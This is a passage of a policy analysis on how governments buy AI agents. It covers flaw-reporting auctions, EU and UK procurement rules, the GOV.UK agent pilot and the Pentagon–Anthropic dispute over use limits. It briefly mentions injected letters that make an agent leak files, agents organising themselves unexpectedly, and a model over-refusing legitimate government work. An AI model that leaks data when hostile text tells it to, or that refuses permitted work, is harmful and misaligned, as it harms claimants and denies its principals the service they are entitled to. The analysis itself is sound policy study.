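In Pram and Schipper's procedure, a mediator tells both vendors about all three items, and each must extend its bid to cover them. A vendor may add items but can't change the prices it has already given. If A adds 12 for human review and B adds 7 for access controls, their totals become 26 and 22. B now wins and receives 26, the second-lowest bid. The rounds continue until neither vendor has anything to add, which takes at most three rounds if both are honest.

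The procedure needs a bonus because a vendor that raises an issue may help its rival win. The buyer pays the bonus to the first and only vendor to name every issue on the final list. The bonus covers the largest profit the vendor might have made by pretending to know less. In the example, each vendor contributed only part of the list, so the buyer pays no bonus.

Pram and Schipper prove that each vendor then does best by being honest at every stage, whatever the others do, as far as that vendor can foresee. The proof assumes that each vendor considers only rivals who have thought of nothing it hasn't. A real vendor that suspected a rival of knowing something more might expect to miss the bonus, and so not report its own discovery.

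The bonus could also be large, since it depends on the greatest possible profit and not on what the vendor actually gave up. If building costs could range from 20 to 30, a single disclosure could earn 10. Vendors might then raise irrelevant issues to collect the bonus, so Pram and Schipper offer a modified version that ignores such issues. They also assume that a vendor knows its cost for an item as soon as it hears of the item, but acknowledge that finding out may take real effort.

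This auction relies less on an expert than Herweg and Schmidt's does, because each vendor prices the new items itself. The winner never makes a loss, and a losing vendor never has to pay. Pram and Schipper present their auction partly as an answer to the view that auctions don't suit complex projects. In 2024, three American agencies, including the Department of Defense, proposed banning reverse auctions, in which vendors bid the price down, for complex design and construction services. Both auctions remain theoretical proposals, and neither paper tests its rules on real bidders.

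### The case for a simple first specification

Herweg and Schwarz (2016) argue in *Optimal Cost Overruns* that renegotiation, which we have so far treated as waste, may be part of a buyer's best strategy. The buyer orders a simple design, expecting to renegotiate it into a more complex one. Their argument applies when vendors' costs differ more for complex designs than for simple ones, because vendors then compete harder for the simple contract.

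Suppose a basic agent is worth 30 to the office and a full one is worth 50. Vendor A can build the basic agent for 20 and the full one for 30, while vendor B would need 22 and 38. If the office auctions the full version, A wins and is paid B's cost of 38, so the office gains 12.

If the office auctions the basic version, both vendors expect to profit from a later upgrade. The upgrade is worth 20 to the office and would cost A 10 and B 16, so with equal bargaining power A expects to gain 5 and B expects to gain 2. A bids 15 and B bids 20. A wins at a price of 20 and later receives 15 more for the upgrade. The final price is 75% above the contract price, which would look very bad in the press, but the office pays 35 in total instead of 38.

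Herweg and Schwarz find that scoring bids on quality as well as price doesn't help such a buyer, because it lets vendors compete on different things, which weakens the pressure to lower prices, and the buyer can obtain the better design later anyway.

The argument depends on renegotiation being reliable and wasting little. In the example, the office does better to order the full version at the start if the upgrade wastes more than 3 or if the talks have more than a 43% chance of failing. The Pentagon's dispute over safety terms arose after it had signed its agreements, which suggests that governments should take the risk of failed talks seriously.

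In the model, the buyer also knows the value of every design from the start, so there are no unforeseen flaws. Starting with a basic agent could therefore work well for features the office can describe now and add later, such as extra languages or a connection to another database. It is a bad way to buy safeguards, because claimants would be using the basic agent while the office and the vendor bargained.

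### Can a vendor prove a flaw in an AI system?

Herweg and Schmidt's auction requires that any industry expert can confirm a reported flaw, knows how to fix it and can estimate the cost of the fix. Some AI hazards meet the first condition. If a vendor finds a letter that makes the agent release another person's file, it can give the letter to the arbitrator to test. If the letter works only once in 200 attempts, the arbitrator will have to try it many times, but the test is still manageable.

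Other flaws are harder to demonstrate. A vendor may warn that once the office's staff get used to the agent, they will approve its decisions without reading them. This could be the most important flaw in the plan, but nobody can show it to an arbitrator until the system has run for months.

The second condition is more troublesome, because experts may agree that an AI system has a flaw without knowing how to remove it. The formula then lacks the repair cost it requires. Herweg and Schmidt also assume that the buyer always wants the project, however many flaws it has. Their model therefore doesn't cover a vendor who finds a flaw that should stop the purchase, even though that report could be more valuable than any other. A government would need a separate reward for such reports, larger than what the vendor expects to earn from the contract.

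Finding an arbitrator may also be difficult, because many people who could judge a frontier system work for the companies that would bid, or hope to.

### Can anyone price it?

An arbitrator can estimate the cost of a short escalator fairly well, but the expected harm from a rare AI failure depends on a probability that nobody has measured. If a failure would cost 500 million, the flaw is worth 0.5 million at a one in a thousand chance of failure and 5 million at one in a hundred. Two competent experts could easily disagree by that factor of ten. The theory allows for errors that cancel out over many reports, but with rare failures it could take decades to learn whether an arbitrator's estimates were too low.

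In an early draft of the paper, Herweg and Schmidt (2016) conceded that an outsider can plausibly price a flaw but would find it harder to say what a new feature is worth to the buyer. Some AI safeguards are repairs, such as closing a hole through which letters leak files, while others, such as an extra monitoring system, are closer to new features. A buyer could avoid much of the argument over value by publishing fixed rewards for a few grades of severity, though vendors would then hide any flaw worth more to them in renegotiation.

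Herweg and Schmidt also point out that the basic reward falls as late repairs become more expensive, because the vendor would have made less from renegotiating, even though early reporting is then more valuable. If a vendor can correct a hosted model with a quick update, the reward in the example rises from 3 to 5, while an early report saves much less. A buyer that cares most about flaws it could not undo later should prefer the larger reward of *v* − *c*, which doesn't fall as late repairs become more expensive.

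### Would vendors report faults in their own models?

In these auctions, vendors report flaws in the buyer's plan. Correcting such a flaw costs every vendor the same, so reporting it does not harm a vendor's chances. Disclosing a fault in the vendor's own model, however, makes only that vendor look worse.

Suppose vendor A's cost is 20 and vendor B's is 22, and A knows that its model has a fault that would cost 5 to fix. If A reports the fault and the office insists on a repair, A's cost rises to 25 and it loses the contract. If A keeps quiet, it wins and makes a profit of 2. The office could offer A more than 2 to report the fault, but it would then be paying a vendor for having a faulty product, and vendors might leave faults in place so they can report them.

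A buyer could instead reward each vendor for faults it finds in its rivals' models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, and an arbitrator can check their claims. But rivals can test only the models they have access to, so they could hardly have reported the early signs that OpenAI's own team noticed before the attack on Hugging Face.

For faults that only the vendor can see, a duty to disclose is probably more useful than a reward. Herweg and Schmidt note that a court could treat a vendor's silence as a breach of its duty of care if the buyer could prove the silence was deliberate. That is normally very hard to prove, but AI developers keep test logs and internal reports that record what they knew and when. A contract could require the vendor to preserve these records and give an investigator access to them after a serious failure.

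### Flaws that no vendor has found

Neither auction can reveal a flaw that no vendor has noticed. In Herweg and Schmidt's model, such a flaw appears when the project is nearly complete, and the buyer can then hire any vendor to fix it. But a government that uses a hosted AI model usually has to renegotiate with its original vendor.

An auction that produces no reports may also falsely reassure the office. Suppose half of all such plans contain a serious flaw, and a vendor that searches has a 60% chance of finding it. If two vendors search independently and report nothing, the chance that the plan is flawed falls to about 14%. If neither has searched, it is still 50%. The office can't distinguish these cases from the lack of reports alone, so it should ask vendors for their test records even if they report no flaws.

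A buyer can also keep the reward open after awarding the contract and let losing vendors and outside researchers claim it. The supplier should not be eligible, since it could withhold flaws it found before the auction and later claim to have just discovered them. Outsiders would need access to a test copy of the system, which the buyer has to arrange before signing the contract.

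## Staged competition in Europe and Britain

European procurement law already allows most of what the models recommend. A buyer may pick a few vendors, pay them for design work, drop the weaker ones in stages, and leave many safety requirements open until late in the process. British law gives buyers more freedom to arrange the stages. But European buyers seldom use the procedure closest to the models, and when the British government set out to buy an AI agent for the whole country, it began with an unpaid pilot.

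### When a European buyer may start without a specification

The main rules are in the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). Any authority may run an ordinary tender, but it needs a reason to hold talks with vendors before they make final offers. Article 26 allows talks when the buyer cannot write precise enough technical specifications by reference to a standard, when the purchase includes design or innovation, when ready-made products need adapting, or when complexity or risk makes talks necessary. A welfare office buying an AI benefits agent could probably give all four reasons.

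Approaching one vendor without a public call for competition is much harder. A buyer may do this if competition is absent for technical reasons, but only when no reasonable alternative exists and the buyer did not cause the lack of competition by writing its requirements too narrowly. A buyer would struggle to show this while several developers offer comparable models. A European authority can therefore rarely negotiate with a single vendor, which Herweg and Schmidt recommend for some projects.

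### Competitive dialogue

In a competitive dialogue, the buyer publishes a notice that describes its needs, sets the award criteria and gives a rough timetable. Firms have at least 30 days to ask to take part. The buyer chooses which firms to invite, though Article 65 requires at least three if enough suitable firms apply. It then discusses any aspect of the purchase with each firm until it has found one or more solutions that would meet its needs. If the notice provided for it, the buyer can drop solutions during the talks by applying the award criteria. The remaining firms submit final tenders based on the solutions they developed in the talks.

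The welfare office could therefore open a dialogue without knowing which records the agent should be unable to read, and let three vendors propose answers. But it could not leave the award criteria open. Suppose it publishes criteria for price, accuracy and speed, then learns during the talks that one vendor's agent is easily misled by claimants' letters. It cannot drop that vendor for this weakness unless a published criterion covers it. A broad criterion such as "quality of safeguards" would solve the legal problem, but officials would have to score safeguards they may not understand.

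Much less can change after the final tenders arrive. Vendors may clarify and refine their tenders at the buyer's request, but neither side may alter essential aspects in a way that is likely to distort competition or discriminate. The buyer can still settle the remaining terms with the winner, within similar limits.

Suppose the office realises at this point that a human must approve every refusal of benefits. If all the tenders already include human review, the office can probably settle who does the review and how quickly. If none do, and adding it would cost one vendor 1 million and another 5 million, the change could affect which vendor should win. The office would then probably have to start again or sign a contract without the safeguard.

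European Union rules let a buyer offer prizes or payments to participants in a dialogue for their design work, but do not require payment or specify what it must depend on. The rules seem to leave room for the fee Dulleck and colleagues recommend, as long as the buyer states the condition for payment in advance and treats every vendor equally.

The confidentiality rules help this scheme because the buyer may not reveal one vendor's solution to another without the first vendor's consent. This prevents the buyer from passing ideas between vendors whose designs it wants to compare, though the vendors may still arrive at the same stock answer independently.

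The same rules cause a problem when only one vendor finds a hazard, because the auctions that reward vendors for reporting flaws depend on sharing what they report. In a dialogue, the buyer can share a confidential discovery only if the vendor consents to sharing that particular information, and a general waiver signed at the start is not enough. The buyer could address this by offering a reward for each flaw in exchange for permission to disclose it.

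### Innovation partnerships

An innovation partnership comes closer to the models because the buyer normally pays for development. The buyer can use one only if existing products do not meet its need. It may appoint one partner or several, each doing separate research. The work proceeds in phases with intermediate targets, and the buyer pays in instalments. After each phase, the buyer may end the partnership or drop some of the partners, provided the procurement documents allowed for this and stated the conditions. It can buy the finished product if the agreed performance levels are met and the agreed maximum cost is not exceeded.

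An invented example shows how this limits the buyer's risk. The office pays three vendors 1 million each to study its claims and propose safeguards. It keeps two and pays each 3 million for a working prototype, then pays one of them 10 million to finish the system. The total is 19 million, but if the first phase shows that no agent would be safe enough, the office can stop after spending 3 million.

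The result then depends on the targets. If the first target is to deliver a safety report, a vendor can collect the instalment by resubmitting an old report. The office needs a target that is easy to check and hard to meet without doing the work. For instance, an outside tester could plant ten faults in a test copy of the system, and the office could pay only the vendors that find at least seven. This would test how thoroughly the vendors search for known kinds of fault, but not whether they could find new kinds.

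The buyer and its partners also cannot negotiate the minimum requirements or the award criteria. If the office makes staff approval of every decision a minimum requirement, and the talks show that tired staff approve everything without reading it, the office cannot negotiate the requirement away. A buyer that is unsure about safety should therefore set only the minimum requirements it would keep whatever it learned.

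Few buyers have used innovation partnerships. The European Commission counted 199 contracts awarded through them between 2016 and 2023, or about 25 a year across the EU, according to European Law Blog's *The EU Innovation Act and R&D procurement* (2026).

### Pre-commercial procurement

Pre-commercial procurement, which the European Commission set out in 2007, separates research from the purchase that may follow. Several vendors compete through successive phases of development, and the buyer shares the risks and benefits with them. Vendors often keep the right to sell what they develop to other customers.

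It falls outside the 2014 directive because of Article 14, under which the research services in question are covered only if the buyer pays for all of the work and receives all of the benefit. A buyer that shares the benefits is usually outside those rules, according to European Law Blog.

This suits a buyer that cannot yet say what would make a system safe, because it can pay several vendors to find out before it commits to buying a system. But the exemption covers only the research, not the later deployment and scaling of what vendors develop, a limit that SPRIND (2025), Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, complains about. The buyer must arrange any purchase of the resulting system separately, which leaves it free not to buy but means even the best vendor cannot be sure of a sale.

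European authorities buy little research of any kind. The Commission puts research and development at 0.6% of public procurement in the EU, compared with 3.5% in the United States, and sees benefits in raising the EU's share to 3%. Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, ‘Buy European’ criteria* (2026) puts the EU's public purchasing at about €2.5 trillion in 2025, so the increase would be from roughly €15 billion a year to €75 billion. These figures cover only spending, so a buyer choosing between procedures cannot tell from them whether vendors that competed in phases produced better designs than a single vendor would have.

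### What the 2026 reform would change

On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a single regulation, the Public Procurement Act, to replace the 2014 directive and two others. It would reduce the number of procedures from five to three, according to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser* (2026). Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regulation Replaces 2014 Directives* (2026) describes the three as an open procedure, a dynamic procedure for repeat purchases and an innovation procedure, all of which would allow negotiation. Competitive dialogue and the innovation partnership would no longer be separate procedures.

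In the innovation procedure, the buyer would start from a challenge facing society, without needing a fixed specification. It would then select proposals, test and validate them, and buy directly from the successful vendor or vendors. According to European Law Blog, the buyer would need an exit strategy, and research would become optional and testing compulsory. That suits AI agents because a vendor can often adapt an existing model, and the main uncertainty is how it will behave in the buyer's setting.

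The proposal would allow up to five years between the decision that a solution has succeeded and the award of the contract to deploy it. An AI vendor could replace its model several times in that period. The original tests would not cover the new model, so the buyer should repeat them on it before awarding the contract.

It is less certain how freely a buyer could limit the number of vendors. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* reported that buyers seemed to lose the power to shortlist candidates on selection criteria in a draft leaked before the proposal, so by default they would have to negotiate with every qualified bidder and eliminate bidders over several rounds. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) warned that the draft's content might change significantly.

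That would make paid design expensive. If eight vendors qualified and each earned the 4 million fee from the earlier example, the total would be 32 million, more than the 20 million it cost to build the system. The buyer would have to pay each vendor less, pay only in later rounds, or not pay at all.

The proposal could also leave a buyer with too few vendors. Cyprus Mail reports that authorities could reject bids with less than 50% European content by value, unless they come from a country that has a trade agreement with the EU and opens its own public purchasing in return. Many leading AI developers are American, so a buyer that rejected bids on this ground might have no second design to compare.

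A separate proposal, the European Innovation Act, would give contracts purely for research, including pre-commercial procurement, their own rules. Neither proposal yet changes what a buyer may do. The political target for concluding negotiations on the procurement regulation is the end of 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*.

### Britain's competitive flexible procedure

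British officials recognised by 2020 that they could not fully specify an AI system before buying it. The Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, published that year, told departments to give vendors a clear statement of the problem instead of a detailed specification. The guidelines also advised departments to revisit their impact assessments at points where they could still stop the project, because a buyer cannot complete an assessment before it knows which system it will get.

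The Procurement Act 2023 made such purchases easier to arrange. It took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 February 2025, according to Mondaq's *Procurement Reform*, and replaced rules derived from EU law. Its competitive flexible procedure lets buyers design their own stages. IPEC (2025) expects this to bring more negotiation and dialogue with suppliers.

In the version the government recommends for AI, the buyer publishes its requirements, shortlists several vendors on their written proposals, and has each build a working prototype in two to six weeks at the vendor's own expense. The buyer awards the contract after seeing the prototypes. The process takes six to ten weeks, compared with at least 24 for a conventional tender. In 2025, two departments intended to use this process to buy a tool to speed up planning decisions, with a two-week building stage and a "demo day".

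A working prototype shows much better than a written promise whether a tool can read a planning application. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because a vendor with two unpaid weeks will spend that time making the demonstration work. A buyer could use the same freedom to add a longer, paid stage for finding hazards, but the recommended version has no such stage.

The Act also gives buyers some room to change safety terms after they sign a contract. Fitzgerald, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *Procurement Pulse UK*, describe new government guidance on modifying a contract because of a "known risk". The buyer must have identified the risk before awarding the contract and adequately described the possible change in the procurement documents. It must also meet the Act's other conditions.

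A welfare office could therefore warn bidders that claimants' letters might manipulate the agent, and that it may require stronger filters if they do. But before anyone had seen isolated agents organise themselves into a group, the office could not have warned bidders about that. To address such a hazard, it would need another legal ground for changing the contract, or a vendor willing to make the change without one.

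### The GOV.UK agent

In 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) began a project to add an AI agent to the government's GOV.UK app. The agent would guide people through major life events, starting with finding work, and could eventually take some actions for them. DSIT (2025) divided the project into three phases. In the first, "Scan", the department learned from AI vendors what their agents could do. It would then pilot the idea and, if the pilot went well, "scale" it through a national purchase.

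DSIT published the tender for the pilot, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), on 18 August 2025 and gave vendors 25 days to apply. The contract was to run from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027. Its value of £0 put it below the threshold for the full procurement rules, so DSIT ran a simpler open competition instead of using the competitive flexible procedure.

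In January 2026, DSIT chose Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for the GOV.UK pilot. The tender had invited "suitable organisations" in the plural, and the government describes this type of pilot as one in which several companies build prototypes at the same time. DSIT's announcement, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, names no other vendor for the pilot and does not say how many applied.

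The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* traces Anthropic's partnership with the government to a declaration of intent from February 2025, six months before the tender. This earlier relationship makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the competition affected the choice. It does not show that the competition was unfair, since DSIT was talking to AI vendors as part of the first phase anyway.

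The tender notice contains no safety conditions and refers vendors to the procurement portal and a tender pack for the conditions of participation and the technical scoring. Some safeguards became public in January. DSIT said using the assistant would be optional, and The Decoder reported that users would control their data and could opt out at any time. City AM, in *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services*, expected a limited rollout before any wider deployment. These are sensible precautions for almost any public AI service, and DSIT could state them without knowing how this agent might fail.

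In a notice before the tender, DSIT said it had deliberately kept the paid phase flexible so that it could apply what it learned from the pilot. The national purchase would go ahead only if using the agent proved "valuable, feasible and deliverable" at a series of checkpoints. Safety might count as part of feasibility, but an agent with a rare but serious fault could still seem to meet all three criteria.

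A small pilot may well miss a fault of that kind. Suppose the agent sends someone's personal details to the wrong person once in every 100,000 conversations. A pilot with 20,000 conversations has an 82% chance of ending with no cases. A national service with five million conversations would have about 50.

It is unclear whether job seekers are using the agent yet. In January, DSIT expected the pilot to start later in 2026. DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* describes the launch of GOV.UK Chat in the app in May, but that is a different tool, which the government built to answer questions from official guidance. In November, the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) announced that the government's own engineers would build AI tools to guide young people in Liverpool into jobs and training. That overlaps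 with the agent's first task, so the government may be developing an alternative to it.

The timetable is tight as well. DSIT intended the paid phase for 2026/27, but if the pilot uses its full extension, it will run until the end of that financial year. The national purchase would then have to be postponed or begin before the results were complete.

### How the pilot compares with the model

| | Model of Dulleck and colleagues | EU innovation partnership | GOV.UK pilot |
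|---|---|---|---|
| **Vendors doing design work** | Two | One or several | One publicly named |
| **Payment for design** | A fee for each vendor | Instalments | None |
| **Condition for payment** | Something observable, stated in advance | Intermediate targets | Winning a later paid contract, if there is one |
| **Freedom to walk away** | Buyer owes any fee already earned | After any phase, if the documents allow it | At any checkpoint, with no fee to pay |

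If Anthropic is the only vendor, DSIT has no second design for comparison. It may still learn a good deal from watching the agent work, especially since Anthropic's engineers are working alongside civil servants. Unlike the buyer in the model, DSIT can therefore observe the vendor's effort, though the civil servants need to know what thorough work looks like.

The vendor's only payment is a chance at the later contract, which gives it a reason to make the pilot succeed but can also discourage it from reporting bad news. Suppose the national contract would bring a profit of £12 million, the government is 50% likely to go ahead with it, and the vendor would then have a 50% chance of winning it. The pilot is then worth £3 million in expected profit to the vendor. If the vendor finds a rare fault and reporting it would cut the government's chance of going ahead to 30%, an honest report would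 reduce that expected profit by £1.2 million. A fee for each serious fault the vendor documented could offset this loss, but a £0 contract includes no such fee.

The pilot's greatest strength is that DSIT can stop without owing the vendor anything or having to justify a large sum already spent. But this also gives the vendor less reason to do expensive work on safeguards that the government may never buy.

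### What a free pilot costs

The case for an unpaid pilot is strongest when nobody knows whether the technology will work. The government risks little public money beyond its staff's time. It sees a real system before it writes the specification for the paid purchase, and it can turn the failures it observes into requirements. A developer that wants a government as a customer may provide its best engineers for free. British departments usually buy access to frontier models through cloud companies that resell them, so a pilot may also be a rare chance to work with the developer directly. Economic models of bidding give some support too, since in several of them the buyer should let losing vendors bear their own costs.

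However, a year of free work is affordable only for a large company. Suppose a pilot needs ten engineers who cost £150,000 each, for a total of £1.5 million. A leading AI developer could easily absorb this, but a firm with annual revenue of £3 million would be spending half of it to compete for a contract it might not get. DSIT's tender notice listed small firms and voluntary organisations as particularly suitable, but few of them could have afforded to lead the work without payment. A government that wants several designs from vendors with different methods may get them only from the few firms rich enough to work for free, and those firms may use similar methods.

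The other objection is that the pilot's winner gains an advantage in the later purchase. Officially, taking part guarantees nothing, but techUK, the technology industry's trade body, told suppliers the pilot had a "clear pathway to production deployment". By the end of the pilot, the winner will know the government's data, staff and systems, and the specification for the paid contract may describe the kind of agent it has already built.

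This advantage can make a free pilot expensive for the government. Suppose two equally efficient vendors could each supply the national service for £24 million, and one spends £3 million of its own money on a pilot. If the experience cuts its cost to £20 million, it can win an auction at its rival's cost of £24 million, leaving a £1 million profit after the cost of the pilot. If the government had instead paid £3 million each for two pilots, both vendors could have supplied the service for £20 million, and competition would have pushed the price down to about that level. The government would have spent £26 million in total, £2 million more than with the free pilot, but it would have had two designs to compare. If the rival expects to lose and does not bid, the free pilot could cost the government more than the two paid ones.

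The government has taken one step to reduce this dependence. City AM and The Decoder report that Anthropic's engineers are to pass on their skills to civil servants so that the government can eventually run the system itself. That would help if the civil servants could also run it on another vendor's model. DSIT could reduce the advantage further by giving all bidders the pilot's test results and failure records before the paid competition, though it would need the right to share them.

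DSIT took a different approach to AI tutoring tools, planning to award up to eight identical contracts for research and development, which are exempt from the Procurement Act (*AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, 2026). With several vendors doing the work, more than one firm would learn what schools need.

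## United States: safety terms disputed after the agreements were signed

The US Department of Defense also hired several AI vendors at once, signing agreements with four developers in the summer of 2025. By February 2026, it was openly in dispute with one of them, Anthropic, over what the military could use Anthropic's model for. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, proposed a standard clause that would have settled the same question in the government's favour, but it had dropped that part by the summer.

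### Four agreements and no specification

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department could spend up to $200 million on each award but did not commit to spending that amount. CDAO (2025) gave the purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", which is too broad to serve as a specification. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the agreements were to run for two years.

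The awards were "other transaction" agreements for prototypes. Congress defined these as agreements other than procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Most federal procurement regulations do not apply to them, so the department and the vendor can negotiate terms that a regulation would otherwise set, such as who owns the results and when the government pays.

These agreements start from a problem because a prototype is built to find out whether a solution is possible. Typically, the department publishes a short statement of what it needs, companies reply with ideas, and the department picks a company and then works out the details with it. A buyer that cannot write its safety requirements in advance needs to be able to settle details this late, but it can also use this process to leave safety out.

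The law requires the department to use competition as far as practicable. If it does so and the prototype succeeds, it may give the same vendor a production contract without a second competition. A term the two sides left vague in a two-year experiment can therefore carry over into a much larger purchase, when the vendor no longer faces competitors.

CDAO did not say in its announcement how many companies applied or how officials compared them. The Pentagon had announced OpenAI's award a month before the others, according to *AI Giants Get $800 Million Defense Department Contracts*, so officials may not have chosen all four companies in a single competition.

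The purchase resembles shortlisting in that four vendors were under agreement, but nothing in the announcement suggests that they worked on a common task, as the vendors do in the model by Dulleck and colleagues, or that their payment depended on how their designs compared.

### Two limits and one demand

Anthropic kept two limits on its model, Claude, refusing to authorise its use for mass surveillance of Americans at home or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses". PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary published on a conservative opinion site, summarises the court record behind the dispute.

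The dispute arose partly because Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work, but kept the two limits. A later disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad made officials more worried that Claude might not perform when they needed it.

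A commercial chatbot's refusal to process an intercepted threat is a design fault. A buyer would struggle to list such faults beforehand, but the vendor can work on them once they appear. The two limits, by contrast, were deliberate, so further engineering would not have removed them.

One argument for the government's position is that Congress and the courts determine what the military may do, and officials answer to them. A company that can withhold lawful uses therefore has a veto over policy that no voter gave it. Another argument is that commanders who plan an operation around a tool need to know beforehand that it will work, and a general limit leaves room to argue about which tasks it covers. The vendor also keeps control of the model after delivery. In an appeals court opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge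 Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised.

Anthropic argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. It had also stated its limits openly. The first argument is about Anthropic's own product, which the company knows best. A model can be unfit for a lawful use, and a vendor that expects its product to fail in a weapon has a good reason not to supply it for one.

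The department could at least test the claim about reliability by comparing how well Claude and trained operators identify targets, and the two sides could agree to lift the limit if the results became good enough. Warnings about reliability are useful to a buyer that cannot judge a system itself, as the city with the autonomous drones found.

The limit on surveillance rests on the vendor's judgment of how a government should behave, because a better model makes mass surveillance easier but no less objectionable. The vendor has no technical knowledge that settles the matter, and the argument from democratic authority is strongest here. Even so, the government's right to decide what is lawful does not oblige a particular company to help with surveillance.

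### Two courts and two definitions

In February 2026, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using its technology. The law firm Baker Botts adds that the government removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

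The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns adversaries that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled the designation under this law unlawful. She found that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reprint of an American news report, quotes her decision.

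The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is broader and covers "any person" who might deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology. On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under this law by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Judge Lin's conclusions and saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions. It held that the law did not require a bad motive, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat reports. It also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for exercising free speech, finding that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing its contract terms, not for advocating AI safety.

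Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate" and that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

Both rulings stood after the September decision. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the appeals ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering all options, including further review.

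The majority's reading could affect what other vendors are willing to disclose, because being open about a restriction doesn't protect a vendor if the restriction itself is the risk. In an invented example, a vendor earns 20 million a year from the department and 50 million from defence contractors that use its model in government work. If disclosing a limit carries a one in ten chance of losing both, the expected loss is 7 million a year, compared with 2 million if only the vendor's own contract were at stake. A vendor might still decide that concealing the limit is riskier, since a model that refused without warning during an operation would harm the vendor far more.

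### Did four vendors protect the Pentagon?

The department had agreements with three other developers, so it could break with Anthropic without losing its supply. Those agreements also gave it more leverage in demanding all lawful uses than it would have had with a sole supplier.

The other agreements did less to help the department stop using Claude, because a rival model under contract is a quick replacement only if it already does the same job. By the time of the dispute, the department and its contractors had built Claude into their systems, and seven months after the designation the department was still removing it.

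Keeping a second vendor's agent ready is worthwhile if a break with the first vendor is likely enough. Suppose it costs 3 million a year to keep the second agent working on the same intelligence reports as the first, and each month without the tool costs the department 4 million. If having the second agent cuts the time needed to switch from ten months to one, it saves 36 million in the year of a break. It therefore pays for itself if the yearly chance of a break is more than one in twelve. Four vendors working on different tasks do not provide this backup.

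Competition between vendors may also weaken safety terms. If the department treats a limit on use as a defect and other developers accept wider use, every vendor learns that even justified limits lose contracts. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, price competition drives out careful diagnosis, and competition to be the most permissive vendor could similarly drive out warnings. The department would need a way to tell whether a vendor dropped a limit because its model had improved or because the vendor needed the money.

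### Would earlier terms have prevented the dispute?

Like most contract problems, the dispute over use terms would have been easier for everyone to resolve before the award. In the first half of 2025, the department could have asked each developer which lawful uses it would refuse, compared the answers, and given the disputed work to another company before anyone had built systems on Claude.

But the contract may already have settled the terms. The appeals court's majority wrote that Anthropic had refused to "relax contractual prohibitions", according to a passage reproduced by PJ Media. If the prohibitions were in the contract, the Pentagon was trying to remove them. Negotiating early helps only if the buyer knows what it will want later, and within about seven months the Pentagon wanted more than its agreement allowed.

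A more durable agreement would have set out how the terms could change. It could have specified who may request a new use, what evidence the vendor needs to refuse on grounds of reliability, and who settles disagreements. It could also have required the vendor to continue the existing service for, say, six months while the department moved to a rival. Neither side knew in July 2025 which operation would lead to a dispute, so both had some reason to accept a fair procedure. Such an agreement could not have made Anthropic accept autonomous weapons, but it might have allowed the relationship to end with a notice period instead of a designation and two lawsuits.

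The department could discover Claude's refusals to read violent intercepts only by trying the model on realistic material, not by negotiating before the award.

### GSA's first draft

Within weeks of the designation, GSA published a draft clause, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing to "produce data outputs" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

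The draft clearly resembled the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic, but it was milder than Baker Botts suggested. The firm saw a direct connection with that dispute and described the draft as making the demand a standard term for every AI vendor. However, GSA specified that the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain its model or alter its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A vendor would presumably have had to switch off filters and usage rules added around the model, but could have kept the refusals the model had learned.

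The agency and the vendor could also agree to change that part of the clause for a particular order, so a vendor with a good safety reason for a limit could have asked for an exception.

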